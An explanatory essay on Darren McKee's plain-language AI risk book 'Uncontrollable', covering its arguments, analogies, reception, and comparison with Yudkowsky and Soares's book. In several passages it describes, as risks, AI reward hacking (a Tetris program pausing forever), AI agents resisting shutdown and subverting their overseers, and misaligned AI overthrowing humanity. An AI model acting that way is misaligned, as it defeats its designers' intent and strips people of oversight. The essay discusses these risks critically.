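# Darren McKee's case for explaining AI risk to the public in plain language

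## What did McKee think was missing, and was he right?

Darren McKee is a Canadian policy adviser whose book *Uncontrollable: The Threat of Artificial Superintelligence and the Race to Save the World*, published in November 2023, explains the dangers of advanced AI to readers with no background in science. By January 2026 he had worked as a policy analyst and senior policy adviser for more than 17 years, according to SGEM (2026), an emergency medicine podcast on which he was a guest. He also hosts *The Reality Check*, a podcast about science and critical thinking, and sits on the board of advisers of AI Governance and Safety Canada, a policy network. His degrees are in experimental psychology and public administration. One reader complained, in a comment under Doppler's *New beginner-friendly book on AI risk and safety*, a notice of the book on a Canadian local news site, that McKee had no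 technical background in AI. That complaint would weigh more against a work of research than against McKee's book, which set out to explain what other people had found.

*AI risk* here means the possibility that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. *AI safety* is the effort to reduce that risk, and the *AI safety community* consists of the researchers, advocates and donors who work on it. Many of them write on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where McKee made much of his case for the book. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) usually means one that far surpasses people at those tasks.

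McKee sets a lower bar for ASI than writers who reserve the term for a machine far beyond any human expert. In the blog review *Uncontrollable* (2025), Bayesian Investor picks out two definitions from McKee's book: a loose early one, "more intelligent than most of us", and a later one, a system that "can complete any intellectual task at an expert human level or above". Near the start of the book McKee predicts ASI in ten years, but after giving the second definition he says that it may be ten years or thirty. Writers who set the higher bar are making a much bolder forecast when they give the same number.

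In *We can't mitigate AI risks we've never imagined* (2023), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, McKee described *alignment* as whether an AI does what we want in the way we want, and *control* as whether we can stop it if it doesn't. Control also includes being able to correct or restrain a system, whatever its goals. Some writers treat the two as one problem, and McKee said he had separated them for ease of communication. One common failure of alignment is *reward hacking*, in which a system meets its measure of success without doing what its designers wanted. McKee's example was a program told not to lose at Tetris, which paused the game indefinitely.

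### The argument of the book

McKee (2023), in *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk*, a post of 25 November on the Effective Altruism Forum, condensed the book into an argument with four steps:

1. AI capabilities are increasing rapidly.
2. People may not be able to align or control advanced AI fully.
3. That creates a risk of serious harm.
4. The uncertainty is great, so prudence calls for action now to make sure that AI develops safely.

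The book has three parts. The first explains what AI is, the second breaks these steps into six problems, and the third covers what institutions and individuals can do. SGEM lists the problems as exponential progress, uncertain timelines, alignment, the failure of simple rules such as Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the gradual loss of control as technology becomes part of daily life, and the resulting risk to society.

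McKee told Greenberg that the parts of the argument depend on each other to some extent. If people could either align or control an advanced system, the other problem would matter less, and slower progress would allow more time for both. He drew the hopeful conclusion that solving any one of these problems would ease the others. A sceptic can also reject the argument at several points. For example, someone who expects shutting a system down to remain easy can accept step 1 in full and still reject step 3.

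The argument is less developed between steps 2 and 3. The Bayesian Investor reviewer, who praised the book highly, thought that McKee did not quite explain why misalignment would lead to extinction, and that a reader with nothing else to go on might instead expect people to live safe but mediocre lives under the care of machines. The book also contains no *scenario*, a step-by-step story of how an AI catastrophe might happen, which other writers often use to try to explain that link.

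Step 4 matters most in practice, and McKee defended it at length on Clearer Thinking. He argued first that people who decide they don't know enough to act effectively support those who think no action is necessary. He also argued that societies usually need years or decades to organise themselves against a problem, so even a danger 20 years off may call for work today. As evidence that large shocks can arrive without warning, he cited *The Economist*'s preview of 2020, which professional analysts prepared in late 2019 and which did not mention a pandemic.

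Greenberg objected that people have limited attention, and that doing nothing is a sensible default for most of the world's problems. McKee agreed. The point about neutrality applies just as well to asteroids or the next pandemic, so it isn't enough by itself to justify putting AI ahead of them. McKee also needs an estimate of how likely the harm is. He looked to surveys of experts, the views of leading figures in the field and the forecasting website Metaculus, though he said none of these was definitive. The estimate doesn't have to be high, since he suggested that a one to ten percent chance of great harm would be enough to affect how people should prepare.

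When McKee called for action, he argued for safe AI innovation rather than a halt. He explained in a later comment that he had thought it better strategy to argue for something desirable than for stopping, and he accepted that strict enough safety requirements might slow development anyway. The measures he named to Greenberg included audits, licences, tighter security at AI companies and tracking of powerful AI chips. Greenberg asked what use such rules would be if capabilities jumped suddenly and the old tests stopped working. McKee proposed that companies write down, before training a new model, what they expect it to be able to do, and that companies whose predictions fail get less freedom to build the next one. This would expose a company that does not understand its own models, but only after it had trained one that surprised it.

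McKee discussed many of the same subjects in a longer interview a few days earlier, on 1 December 2023. The published notes to Future of Life Institute's *Darren McKee on Uncontrollable Superintelligence* (2023) list nine segments, on subjects including the speed of AI cognition, the reliability of AI systems, whether AIs will seek self-preservation, and concrete safety proposals. More than sixteen minutes went to planning for multiple AI scenarios, and about two and a half to whether alignment has a unified solution. One heading mentions a "virus analogy", but none mentions how to explain AI risk to the public, so the episode is better evidence of what McKee wanted people to understand than of how he thought it should be explained.

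### The missing book

McKee wrote the book to fill a gap. In the announcement, McKee acknowledged that there were plenty of useful posts, podcasts and articles on AI safety, but wrote that there was no up-to-date book that dealt entirely with the issue and suited people new to it, including those with no science background.

McKee saw the need for a plain-language book before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made AI a household subject. In June of that year, McKee (2022) told LessWrong readers in *FYI* that he had drafted 30,000 words of a book for a general audience. He said that it was for their friends and that they would learn little from it themselves. By the following summer he thought such books were overdue, and he argued in a 2023 comment that a large donor should have spent up to $1 million several years earlier on five to ten accessible books about AI safety, biological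 risks and similar subjects, so that people would have had something to discuss, hand out and draw on for other material. McKee (2023) mentioned in *Seeking Input to AI Safety Book for non-technical audience* that his own book had received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which finances work on AI risk among other things.

McKee wrote the book for friends, relatives, some policy makers and anyone else new to the subject. He had a political reason to reach them. In a passage from the book that he later posted on LessWrong, he warned that small groups were largely deciding how ASI would develop, and that people who did not engage with the issue would leave their future to those groups.

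McKee kept the technical level low because he thought a book written for people who like science might lose everyone else, while a general and engaging book was unlikely to lose the scientists. He added that many influential people have no science background. The book therefore relies on everyday examples and avoids the field's vocabulary.

The argument is plausible, but McKee offered no figures for it, and it addresses only whether scientific readers will put up with plain writing, not whether they will get much out of it. In his announcement, McKee warned people who already followed AI safety that little in the book would be new to them. The Bayesian Investor reviewer, one such person, found nearly everything familiar but still modestly changed his mind, though he is only one reader and a sympathetic one.

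McKee was in a position to know whether the book he described already existed, since he had set out to read every non-technical book on AI while writing his own. AISafety.info, which produces introductory material on AI safety, has published a reading list that describes what the earlier books require of readers. The three best known fall short of McKee's description in different ways.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) first made the case to the public, but AISafety.info lists it among the books for people who want to go into detail, which may take much longer to read. Bostrom also wrote before deep learning, the method behind today's AI, came to dominate the field, so he does not discuss large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. AISafety.info lists Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) among the introductions that assume no prior knowledge, but recommends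 it to people with some interest in machine learning, which many of the friends and relatives McKee had in mind would not have.

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) comes much closer. AISafety.info says Russell keeps things simple without oversimplifying, and tells readers not to be scared off by the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", a technique in which a machine learns what people want by interacting with them. Russell emphasizes his own laboratory's approaches, but his subject is the problem of making powerful AI compatible with humans, and he assumes no training. The list of accessible introductions also includes Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014), Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), which explains the core ideas and describes the people who hold them.

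McKee's claim therefore depends heavily on the word "up-to-date". The claim holds against every book on the list, but without that qualification Russell's book alone would make it doubtful. The qualification is reasonable, because by late 2023 most newcomers had met AI as a chatbot, and a book from 2019 could not explain how that chatbot worked or why its makers did not fully understand it. But the central reasoning had been available for years in a form that a patient lay reader could follow, and AISafety.info still describes Bostrom's arguments as influential. McKee could add current technology and an easier introduction. At least some of the people he hoped would pass the book on agreed that it was needed. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied to the announcement that it was good to have one up-to-date book to recommend widely.

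### Concern and understanding

An updated AISafety.info list, *What are some good books about AI safety?*, now calls *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) the latest layman's introduction. McKee's book is three years old, and its subject, as he joked to Greenberg, changes in a way that birds do not. The Bayesian Investor reviewer found no clear example of obsolescence after 14 months, but a claim that rested on the book being current weakens as the book ages.

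McKee also saw a larger gap than the one in bookshops. He told Doppler that there was "a significant disconnect" between AI's growing capabilities and the public's understanding of them. In December 2025, the page for *The Introduction to Darren McKee's Uncontrollable*, a bonus episode of his own podcast, The Reality Check, still described AI safety as "underrated".

Opinion surveys have found more Americans concerned than excited about AI, which is hard to reconcile with McKee's claim if he meant that the public is not worried. But his complaint to Doppler was about understanding, and these surveys measure concern.

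McKee told Greenberg that some people accept that AI is a threat because they saw the *Terminator* films decades ago, while others dismiss the threat because they saw the same films and know they are fiction. A poll would count the first group as concerned, though neither group has much of a reason for its view. Someone can also think AI is moving too fast because they worry about jobs or deepfakes, or dislike the companies involved, without ever having heard of alignment.

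McKee also said that if people are asked whether a disaster like the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID pandemic could happen again, they will probably answer "yes, of course", yet they don't think about it on an ordinary day. A poll question prompts people in the same way, so it can show how many will agree that AI might threaten human survival when someone raises the possibility. To find out whether they understand the argument, a pollster would have to ask a harder question, such as why the makers of an AI system cannot simply write down its goals, or why switching it off might not work.

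## How does the book explain AI risk without technical language?

McKee prepares readers for such questions by introducing a concept through an experience that nearly everyone has had before applying it to a machine. He told Greenberg on Clearer Thinking that he would look at a debate among people who work on AI safety, identify the concept behind their concern, and open a chapter with that concept in general terms.

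McKee could avoid technical language because most of the concepts are not specific to AI. In any field, people respond to incentives, rivals put pressure on each other, and nobody knows the future. McKee also thought that people in AI safety tend to forget how much they have learned, so they talk in shortcuts and jargon. He tried to imagine how the words would sound to someone new to the subject, and wrote for people who "aren't even sure what AI is".

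McKee drew his examples from what people know best, such as music, food and their own childhood. He tried them on different people, and asked peers and acquaintances outside the field to look at the book. This was sensible, since specialists have trouble guessing where newcomers will get lost. But McKee did not tell Greenberg which examples had failed, and a reader who finds an example clear may still not see what it implies about AI.

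### Tidying up before a party

McKee illustrated the method with reward hacking. Guests are coming to dinner, so you tidy, dust and vacuum. Then time runs short, and you stuff the remaining clutter into a drawer or a closet. The room looks clean without being clean. His Tetris program, which paused the game so as never to lose, did something similar:

| | Before the party | The Tetris program |
|---|---|---|
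| What someone wanted | A clean home | Good play |
| What counted as success | Guests see no clutter | The game is not lost |
| The shortcut | Fill the closet | Pause the game forever |
| What went wrong | The mess is still there | Nobody is playing Tetris |

AI designers often cannot measure what they want, so they reward something they can measure and hope the two go together. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour the designers never considered. A host expecting guests is in much the same position, because making a good impression takes less work than cleaning the home. McKee argued that people can more easily understand an AI responding to incentives in perverse ways because they know that they all do it themselves.

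The comparison is weakest on knowledge and intent. The host knows what a clean home is and hopes nobody opens the full closet, but a program can exploit a loophole without knowing what its designers wanted or trying to fool anyone. The host also sets the goal, whereas an AI's goal is set by its designers, who may not discover the shortcut until it has done harm. They can't simply look inside the system to find it, either. As McKee told the website Writers N Authors in an interview about the book, no one can say precisely why a system like ChatGPT gives the response it does.

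The stakes also differ, because a more capable AI may find more loopholes, including some that people cannot detect, whereas a messy closet doesn't become more dangerous as the host gets better at tidying.

The Tetris example also shows that AI systems can cheat in ways people usually don't. McKee told Greenberg that newcomers don't expect machines to do things that look stupid to us, and that a human player wouldn't typically pause the game forever. Someone who had heard only the closet example might expect AI systems to cheat the way people do, and look for trouble in the wrong places.

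### The power of intelligence

Greenberg thought that people who explain AI risk often fail to convey why intelligence matters so much. McKee devotes his first chapter to this subject, and he said the chapter "really isn't about AI at all". One of its themes is that we now take for granted many things people once considered impossible, from recorded music to rockets.

McKee's most everyday example is baking cookies. The Charlatan, the student newspaper of Carleton University in Ottawa, opened its review of the book with his remark that humans are the only living things that have ever baked them. Turning grain, sugar and heat into a cookie takes a good deal of understanding about the world, even though baking seems simple. McKee argues that people have used such understanding to rearrange matter into cars and computers, and that a system with more insight might find possibilities we have missed.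 He mentioned research in which people used Wi-Fi signals to work out where others were in a room. The signals had been passing through people's homes for years before anyone knew they could reveal this, and it is hard to guard against a possibility nobody has thought of.

The cookie example makes the step to superintelligence seem shorter than it is. People developed farming, milling and ovens over many generations, through trial and error and a great deal of cooperation. A sceptic can agree that intelligence made cookies possible and still doubt that a very intelligent machine could do without the time, the experiments and the cooperation.

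McKee shows how large a gap in capability can be by asking readers to compare themselves at four with themselves at thirty or forty. "In a way, you are your own super intelligence," he told Greenberg. The four-year-old is slower than the adult and also cannot imagine most of what the adult will be able to do. This is probably his most efficient example, since every reader has been both. But it illustrates only capability, not danger, because few children have reason to fear the adult they will become, who will usually still care about many of the same people.

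McKee uses a chess program to answer newcomers who want to know exactly how an AI would defeat us. If he played the best chess program in the world, he would lose, though nobody could list the moves in advance. We can therefore be confident of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. McKee admitted that this doesn't fully satisfy everyone, and their dissatisfaction is reasonable. We are sure about the chess program because it plays by fixed rules and has a long record of beating people. Someone who doubts AI risk usually doubts that there will be such a contest at all, which the example assumes.

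### Whose values, and who can switch it off?

McKee covers alignment in two chapters, and the first is a simple introduction built on Asimov's laws. The laws require a robot never to harm a human or let one come to harm through inaction, then to obey orders, and then to protect itself. They are useful for showing that simple rules don't work, because many readers know them from fiction and they look like a solution. McKee asks, for example, whether a robot under these laws could perform surgery, which injures a patient to remove a cancer.

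The Bayesian Investor reviewer thought this question had lost its force by early 2025, because AI systems already had enough common sense to answer it wisely. He found the clause about inaction much more frightening. An AI that took it literally would redirect most of the world's resources from beer, skiing and fancy churches to curing cancer and depression. His version needs no more technical knowledge than McKee's, and it is less dated because the trouble comes from an AI that understands the rule perfectly and follows it.

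McKee uses the example of ordering a pizza with four people to show why alignment is hard even among humans. One wants pepperoni, another eats no meat, and a third doesn't like the restaurant, and values and ethics are harder to agree on than toppings. Greenberg distinguished between getting an AI to do what its creator wants and getting it to do what humanity wants, and McKee agreed. Even if someone solved the technical problem, McKee said, people would still have to settle who decides, and nobody had elected Sam Altman of OpenAI or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

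The pizza example helps explain only the question of who decides. Unlike AI designers, all four diners can assume they will get what they ask for. A reader who remembered this example but forgot the closet one would mistake alignment for a political problem.

To explain control, McKee starts with the smartphone. It seems to be under your control because you chose it and own it, but going without one would be very hard, and you can't really use one without accepting the user agreements or connecting to the internet. McKee expects the same to happen with AI. People will welcome it because they like what it does and because companies and governments gain from it, and once they have reorganised their lives around it, they will find it very hard to back out. The Bayesian Investor reviewer thought this part of the argument was not quite conclusive but more than enough "to create a presumption of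 danger".

McKee answers the question "Can't we just shut it off?", a heading in the book, by comparing AI to the internet. Commerce and hospitals depend on the internet, and its equipment is spread over so many places that when one part fails, another still works. Nobody has built a switch to turn it off. Governments and companies would first have to agree on when to use one, and the switch would be an ideal target for terrorists. An advanced AI system might likewise run on many servers in many countries.

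Greenberg liked the analogy but pointed out that the internet doesn't resist being switched off, whereas an AI agent, a system that acts in pursuit of a goal, might have an incentive to subvert the people trying to stop it. McKee immediately agreed and called such analogies "mental stepping stones". He said that AI was not quite like the internet or nuclear weapons, and that the differences might be cause for more concern.

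Some differences between AI and the internet are also reasons for less concern. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it tomorrow, which nobody can do with the internet, and McKee said he was describing systems some years away. The larger difficulty is that everyday life offers no good example of what Greenberg had in mind. Phones and networks can show how people come to depend on a technology, but no everyday device tries to stop its owner from turning it off. The argument that people could lose control of AI in the strongest sense depends on such behavior, which readers have to imagine without a familiar experience.

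### Weather, pandemics and free marijuana

McKee introduces probability through the weather forecast, because that is where most people regularly see probabilities. Someone who takes an umbrella because there is an 80% chance of rain is making a decision under uncertainty. The example teaches people how to act on a probability, but it may lead them to put too much trust in how the number was produced. Forecasters have decades of records and find out the next day whether it rained. There is no such record for advanced AI, and McKee told Greenberg that "everyone is kind of guessing", though some guesses are better than others. The Charlatan's reviewer repeated a 10% chance of extinction from the book and asked whether the benefits of AI were worth it, without indicating that the figure was less reliable than a rain forecast.

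McKee teaches readers to expect surprises by asking them to imagine that it is December 2019 and they are home for the holidays, reading *The Economist*'s preview of 2020. The issue did not predict the pandemic. According to Brookings' *The World in 2020, as forecast by The Economist* (2020), it was 150 pages long and optimistic about health care. The word "epidemic" appeared on page 143, in an article about plants that store carbon. The article quoted an American surgeon general on AIDS.

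But Brookings also says the issue closed for print on 5 November 2019. The outbreak was not yet public knowledge, so the magazine could not have reported the disease that McKee faults it for missing. It could have discussed the general danger of a pandemic, which, as McKee himself said, epidemiologists had described as a matter of when rather than if. The example is therefore good evidence that nobody can count on knowing in advance when a disaster will happen, but weaker evidence that experts fail to foresee whole kinds of danger.

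McKee also tells the story of the Wright brothers. *The New York Times* predicted that powered flight was one to ten million years away, about two months before it happened. In 1901, one of the brothers had himself said it was 50 years away. The story is a useful reply to anyone who thinks a technology can't be near because it sounds like science fiction, although it doesn't show which of today's improbable technologies will arrive.

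McKee, a former foresight analyst, also recommends exploring futures that are plausible but not necessarily probable. In the book's oddest example, he imagines someone in 2006 predicting that within 15 years an American government would give out free marijuana to get people vaccinated during a pandemic. By McKee's account, Washington State did just that. He conceded to Greenberg that with an open mind "very little ends up not being plausible". That is a problem for a writer who wants readers to take one danger seriously, because many harmless futures are plausible too.

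### How the chapters fit together

McKee gives AI timelines and AI risk a chapter each. Someone may expect very capable AI soon and still doubt that it will do harm within five years, and asking about both at once hides where people disagree. Greenberg said he similarly asks newcomers to imagine an AI that does a job as well as 99% of the people who do it, and discusses what would follow before raising when such an AI might exist.

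McKee wanted each idea to lead into the next and to come in pieces of a reasonable size. He gave control its own chapter partly because a single chapter on alignment and control would have been too long. Each chapter opens with a short overview and closes with four to eight key messages, an idea he had also seen in Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. He included these for people who pick up a book from time to time and lose their place. The Charlatan's reviewer, who called the book a quick read, found the lists of key messages needlessly repetitive. In November 2024, a Goodreads reader who enjoyed the conversational tone complained that the first few chapters were slow and chapters 8 and 9 very dense.

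### What McKee left out

The book sometimes leaves out a technical term but keeps the idea. McKee told Greenberg that it contains no conditional probability and no Bayesian probability, "at least by name". These are the standard tools for working out how likely one thing is given another, and for revising a belief as evidence comes in. A lay reader can do a little of both without knowing the terms.

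He also left out the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Readers lose little without the term, but the idea answers one of the most natural objections to AI risk, that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be good. None of the everyday examples McKee described to Greenberg answers that objection directly.

The book spends about a paragraph on consciousness. McKee said that he loves the subject and might write about it one day, but an AI doesn't need to be conscious to cause harm, any more than a virus does. He was right to be brief, since his argument doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. The book also spends a couple of paragraphs on whether AI systems "really" have goals. He answers that they act as if they do, which is good enough. The Future of Life Institute interview, by contrast, has an almost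 twelve-minute segment covering AI goals.

McKee's brief treatment of goals is a bigger drawback. It establishes that a system can be dangerous whatever is going on inside it, but doesn't explain how a system might come to act on goals that its makers never chose. The Bayesian Investor reviewer noticed a similar gap in the discussion of Asimov's laws. Telling a present-day AI to obey the laws sets up conflicts with other pressures on its goals, and he suspected that McKee skipped this because there was little to say about it without becoming more technical. Where McKee leaves out the mechanism, readers have to trust someone who understands it. The Goodreads reader observed that the book tends to rely on expert judgement rather than reasoning from first principles, and thought this understandable in a book meant to be accessible.

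McKee knew that trust had limits, and made an exception for image generators, which produce pictures from a written description. His account of how they work is the most complicated passage in the book. He included it because he thought that telling people nobody fully understands these systems would not be enough to show them why. The book also explains neural networks, the layered programs behind modern AI, whose design was inspired by brain cells. The Charlatan's reviewer praised the clarity of such explanations but wrongly told readers that an artificial network "imitates the body".

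## How was the book received, and how far did it reach?

The physicist Max Tegmark recommended *Uncontrollable* on Twitter about a week after it came out, calling it "captivating, balanced and remarkably up-to-date" (Tegmark, 2023). His own *Life 3.0* covers some of the same ground. On the book's Amazon page, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, called it the most accessible and engaging introduction to the risks of AI that he had read. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who directed the Global AI Risk Initiative at a Canadian think tank, thought it well suited to policy makers.

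These endorsers could tell whether McKee had got the subject right, but because none of them was new to it, they were less able to judge whether a newcomer would follow him. Endorsers can also be generous with praise. Tegmark later called Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "the most important book of the decade", but McKee doesn't think it is the right book to give a beginner.

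In *Giving away copies of Uncontrollable by Darren McKee*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 14 December, Greg Colbourn (2023) offered to buy the book for anyone who sent him an address. He hoped recipients would pass it on, and was open to giving local groups money to distribute more. By 8 January he had moved the scheme to Impact Books, where people could order a free copy. Colbourn called the book the best introduction to AI risk for 2023 and 2024, and surprisingly quick to read. He found the ending a little disappointing, because McKee's reasons for hope seemed to be that the future is uncertain and that despair doesn't help. An organiser in Australia asked about buying in bulk in a comment on McKee's announcement of the book.

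Giving books away made sense because the people McKee most wanted to reach were unlikely to look for a book on AI safety. But there is no public count of how many copies were given away or how many recipients read them.

### Readers and ratings

Readers familiar with better-known books about AI often preferred McKee's. On Goodreads, William Kiely recommended it to anyone who would read only one book about AI, and ranked it above those by Bostrom, Russell and Christian. Another reader, Jordan, compared it with the same three books and put it at the top of his recommendations. The Bayesian Investor reviewer called it "by far the best introduction" for people who know little about AI. One reader whom McKee failed to convince instead recommended *The Coming Wave*, a book about the dangers of new technology, and also thought Russell's book was balanced.

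The reviewer for The Charlatan, a student newspaper, was probably closer to the reader McKee had in mind. The reviewer found the book clear, if at times repetitive, called the developments it describes "genuinely terrifying", and ended by asking how high the chance of extinction has to be before people start asking questions. This was about the best response McKee could have hoped for, though it came from one person. In April 2025 a Goodreads reader reported a more modest effect. She understood the argument a bit better, was more open to it, and was more likely to read something else on the subject if she came across it. One introductory book may not be able to do much more for a reader with doubts.

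The most recent available Goodreads count dates from July 2025, when the book had 60 ratings and an average of 4.2 out of 5. A copy of the page from April shows how the ratings had changed:

| Rating | April 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 30 | 32 |
| Four stars | 11 | 13 |
| Three stars | 7 | 11 |
| Two stars | 3 | 3 |
| One star | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 52 | 60 |

The eight additional ratings average 3.75, compared with about 4.3 for the first 52. Eight ratings are too few to establish a trend, but a drop would not be surprising, because a book's first raters often include people who know the author or care about the cause.

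The written reviews fit that pattern. Eight of the 23 on Goodreads in April 2025 dated from the first three weeks after publication, and all eight were favourable. Six of those came from accounts with only one or two reviews, so their owners may have joined the site, or at least started reviewing, because of this book. One of the eight reviewers said McKee was a friend. A later reviewer, a student who hoped to work in AI safety, said McKee had given him a free audiobook. At least five others had already read widely about AI or described themselves as knowledgeable. Most of the rest didn't say what they had believed beforehand, so nobody can tell what share McKee persuaded and what share already agreed with him.

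Two reviews on the Amazon page repeat text from Goodreads, so adding up reviews from different sites would overstate the size of the audience. On Audible, one enthusiastic listener described McKee as a mentor.

### Sales and press coverage

There appear to be no public sales figures for the book. Its Amazon page advertised it as a number one bestseller on Amazon's Canadian site, without saying in which category or for how long. In May 2024, the same page on the American site ranked the Kindle edition 823,678th in the Kindle Store. That rank excludes paperbacks, audiobooks and free copies ordered elsewhere, but it suggests that few Americans were buying the electronic edition six months after its release.

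No major newspaper seems to have reviewed the book. Most of the coverage came from podcasts or from places where McKee had some connection. *Artificial intelligence is evolving; we aren't keeping up* was a feature in the Queen's Journal, the student newspaper of Queen's University, where McKee had studied. The Charlatan's review mentioned a talk he had given at Carleton. He also discussed the book on *Inside Policy Talks*, the podcast of the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, an Ottawa think tank, so it at least reached people interested in Canadian policy.

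By the end of 2025 the book had a small place in the literature. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), published on the legal and security site Lawfare, listed it with the books by Bostrom, Tegmark and Russell in a long line of works on catastrophic threats from AI. The article was a full-length review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and mentioned McKee's in only half a line.

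### A book with an institute behind it

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and Nate Soares is its president. Little, Brown, a commercial publisher, released their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on 16 September 2025. MIRI (2025) described the book as the main recent focus of its communications team, which prepared the launch and arranged interviews. MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) provided discussion questions for reading groups and mentioned that free copies and help finding facilitators might be available.

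In its appeal to donors that winter, *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI said it expected to spend about $7.1 million for the year on all its work, including its book. It also said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than the book earned. McKee had a grant, narrated his own audiobook and held the rights to the recording.

According to the appeal, the book reached seventh place on a *New York Times* nonfiction list and made *The New Yorker*'s list of the year's best books. The book's website names the BBC, CNN, *The Guardian* and *The Atlantic* among the outlets that mentioned it.

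A book can make a bestseller list without reaching the general public. In *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong thread about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one commenter wondered what the ranking meant when the book had so few Amazon reviews. McKee thought the AI safety community could largely account for 6,000 to 8,000 sales by itself, partly by paying for book groups. A commenter who worked at MIRI replied that he had subtracted a similar figure from the lowest estimate of sales so far and still found signs of interest from outside the community. He added that they would learn more from a second wave of sales.

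The same commenter said that, unfortunately, McKee's book "does not appear to have worked". He hadn't read it, and said the reason might have nothing to do with its quality or with McKee's sense of what the public likes. McKee's explanation was that he lacked name recognition, an existing following and institutional support. He said that whenever people do read the book, they seem to really like it.

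McKee's explanation is plausible, since he had no staff to tell readers about the book. But the comparison can't show that *Uncontrollable* would have done as well with the same backing, because Yudkowsky and Soares also had a more startling title and published almost two years later, when far more people were using AI. A quarter of the Goodreads raters gave McKee's book three stars or fewer, which is a decent record but doesn't quite match his description.

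Buck Shlegeris (2025), who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, unintentionally gave some of the best evidence of how little attention McKee's book had received. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he wrote of the 2025 book that it felt like "a shocking oversight that no one wrote it earlier", and that he knew of no resource for laypeople half as good at making the basic case. He may have meant only that no one had written a book with those particular arguments. Still, McKee had announced his own book to the same community 22 months before, and Shlegeris didn't mention it.

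### McKee's review

McKee published a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* two days after its release. He disclosed a possible conflict of interest and said he thought his own book was the better introduction for a curious layperson. He also said he had wanted the new book to replace his as the one to hand people, and that he couldn't tell whether his objections came from experience or taste. He isn't a neutral reviewer, but his openness about this helps readers discount his verdict.

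McKee liked the book's explanation that engineers grow AI systems instead of building them. He also liked its use of evolution to show how a process can produce creatures that defeat its apparent purpose, as people do when they use birth control. His main complaint about the style was that many chapters open with parables, some about aliens. He had used everyday examples himself, including food poisoning to introduce risk. He feared that strange openings and scattered technical detail would lose readers with no background in science. He preferred the book's story about leaded petrol because it really happened.

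Readers disagreed about this. One commenter, who writes about AI safety for different audiences, shared McKee's disappointment. Another, who tried to read the book as a layperson would, enjoyed all the parables and found the leaded petrol story one of the dullest. The AI news site Transformer called the book a chore to read in its *Book Review*, while Shlegeris enjoyed the writing throughout. All of them already followed AI safety, so they were guessing how other people would react, as McKee admitted he was.

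McKee also thought the book's arguments were too short to support its claim that everyone will die, which it says is no exaggeration. He pointed to a passage that says it might help if more people understood how worried the experts are, but spends only a few lines on their worries. The book addresses many objections on a website, which readers reach through a printed code at the end of each chapter. McKee expected most people to ignore the codes, especially those listening to the audiobook. A commenter who had worked on the website disagreed, expecting that most buyers would never finish the book but that many people would read at least some of the free material online.

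Two reviewers who were not selling a competing book agreed that the authors had not proved their case. Kraus thought the case depended on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Shlegeris accepted something like the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone if people built it with today's methods in today's world. But he argued that researchers may have years of experience with powerful AI by the time superintelligence arrives, and the book says almost nothing about why this wouldn't help. If he is right, the authors would have to add a new argument, because explaining the existing ones at greater length would not be enough.

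### Would a longer book persuade more people?

McKee wanted Soares and Yudkowsky's book to be at least 20% longer. Soares gave its length as about 60,000 words in *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, so a 20% increase would add about 12,000. McKee estimated that his own book was 40 to 60% longer than theirs, because his audiobook runs over ten hours and theirs over six. The estimate is rough because narrators read at different speeds, and one listener preferred McKee's narration at 1.2 times the normal speed.

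One commenter replied with two guesses. A book 20% longer would find about 20% fewer readers, and the extra material would convince something like another 5% of those who read it. The commenter concluded that more length would be a mistake. But that depends on a number the commenter didn't give, which is how many readers the shorter book persuades. Suppose the shorter book has 1,000 readers and the longer one 800:

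| Share persuaded by the shorter book | People persuaded by the shorter book | People persuaded by the longer book |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 120 |
| 20% | 200 | 200 |
| 40% | 400 | 360 |

By the commenter's own guesses, if the shorter book persuades a share *p* of its readers, it persuades 1,000*p* people, and the longer one persuades 800 × (*p* + 0.05). The shorter book therefore persuades more people only if it convinces more than 20% of its readers, which would be a high share for a book claiming that a new technology will kill everyone.

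McKee disputed the first guess rather than making this point. He doubted that 20% more length would change the number of readers much. If he is right and the loss is, say, 5% of readers instead of 20%, the longer book persuades more people unless the shorter one already convinces 95% of its readers.

The MIRI commenter replied that length has strong effects near certain thresholds, even among elite readers, and McKee noted that his addition would still keep the book under 300 pages. Neither had data. McKee agreed that a test would be nice but thought it impossible, which is nearly true for a printed book. But a publisher could give two versions of a single chapter to a few hundred people with no interest in AI, then see who finishes and who changes their mind. This would measure persuasion, though not how many people decline to pick up a thicker book in a shop.

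How much the argument matters depends on whether the two books compete. McKee thought they did, since many of the people he wants to reach read only a couple of nonfiction books a year and won't read two about AI risk. Another commenter argued that the community should unite behind the MIRI book even if a better one existed, because nobody could transfer its brand and publicity to another title. McKee answered that recommending his book alongside it would take little effort. In the comments on Shlegeris's review, someone suggested that a successful book creates demand for others, including ones by people who disagree with it, as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had done. If so, McKee may gain from the attention the MIRI book attracted.

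### Safe innovation or a halt

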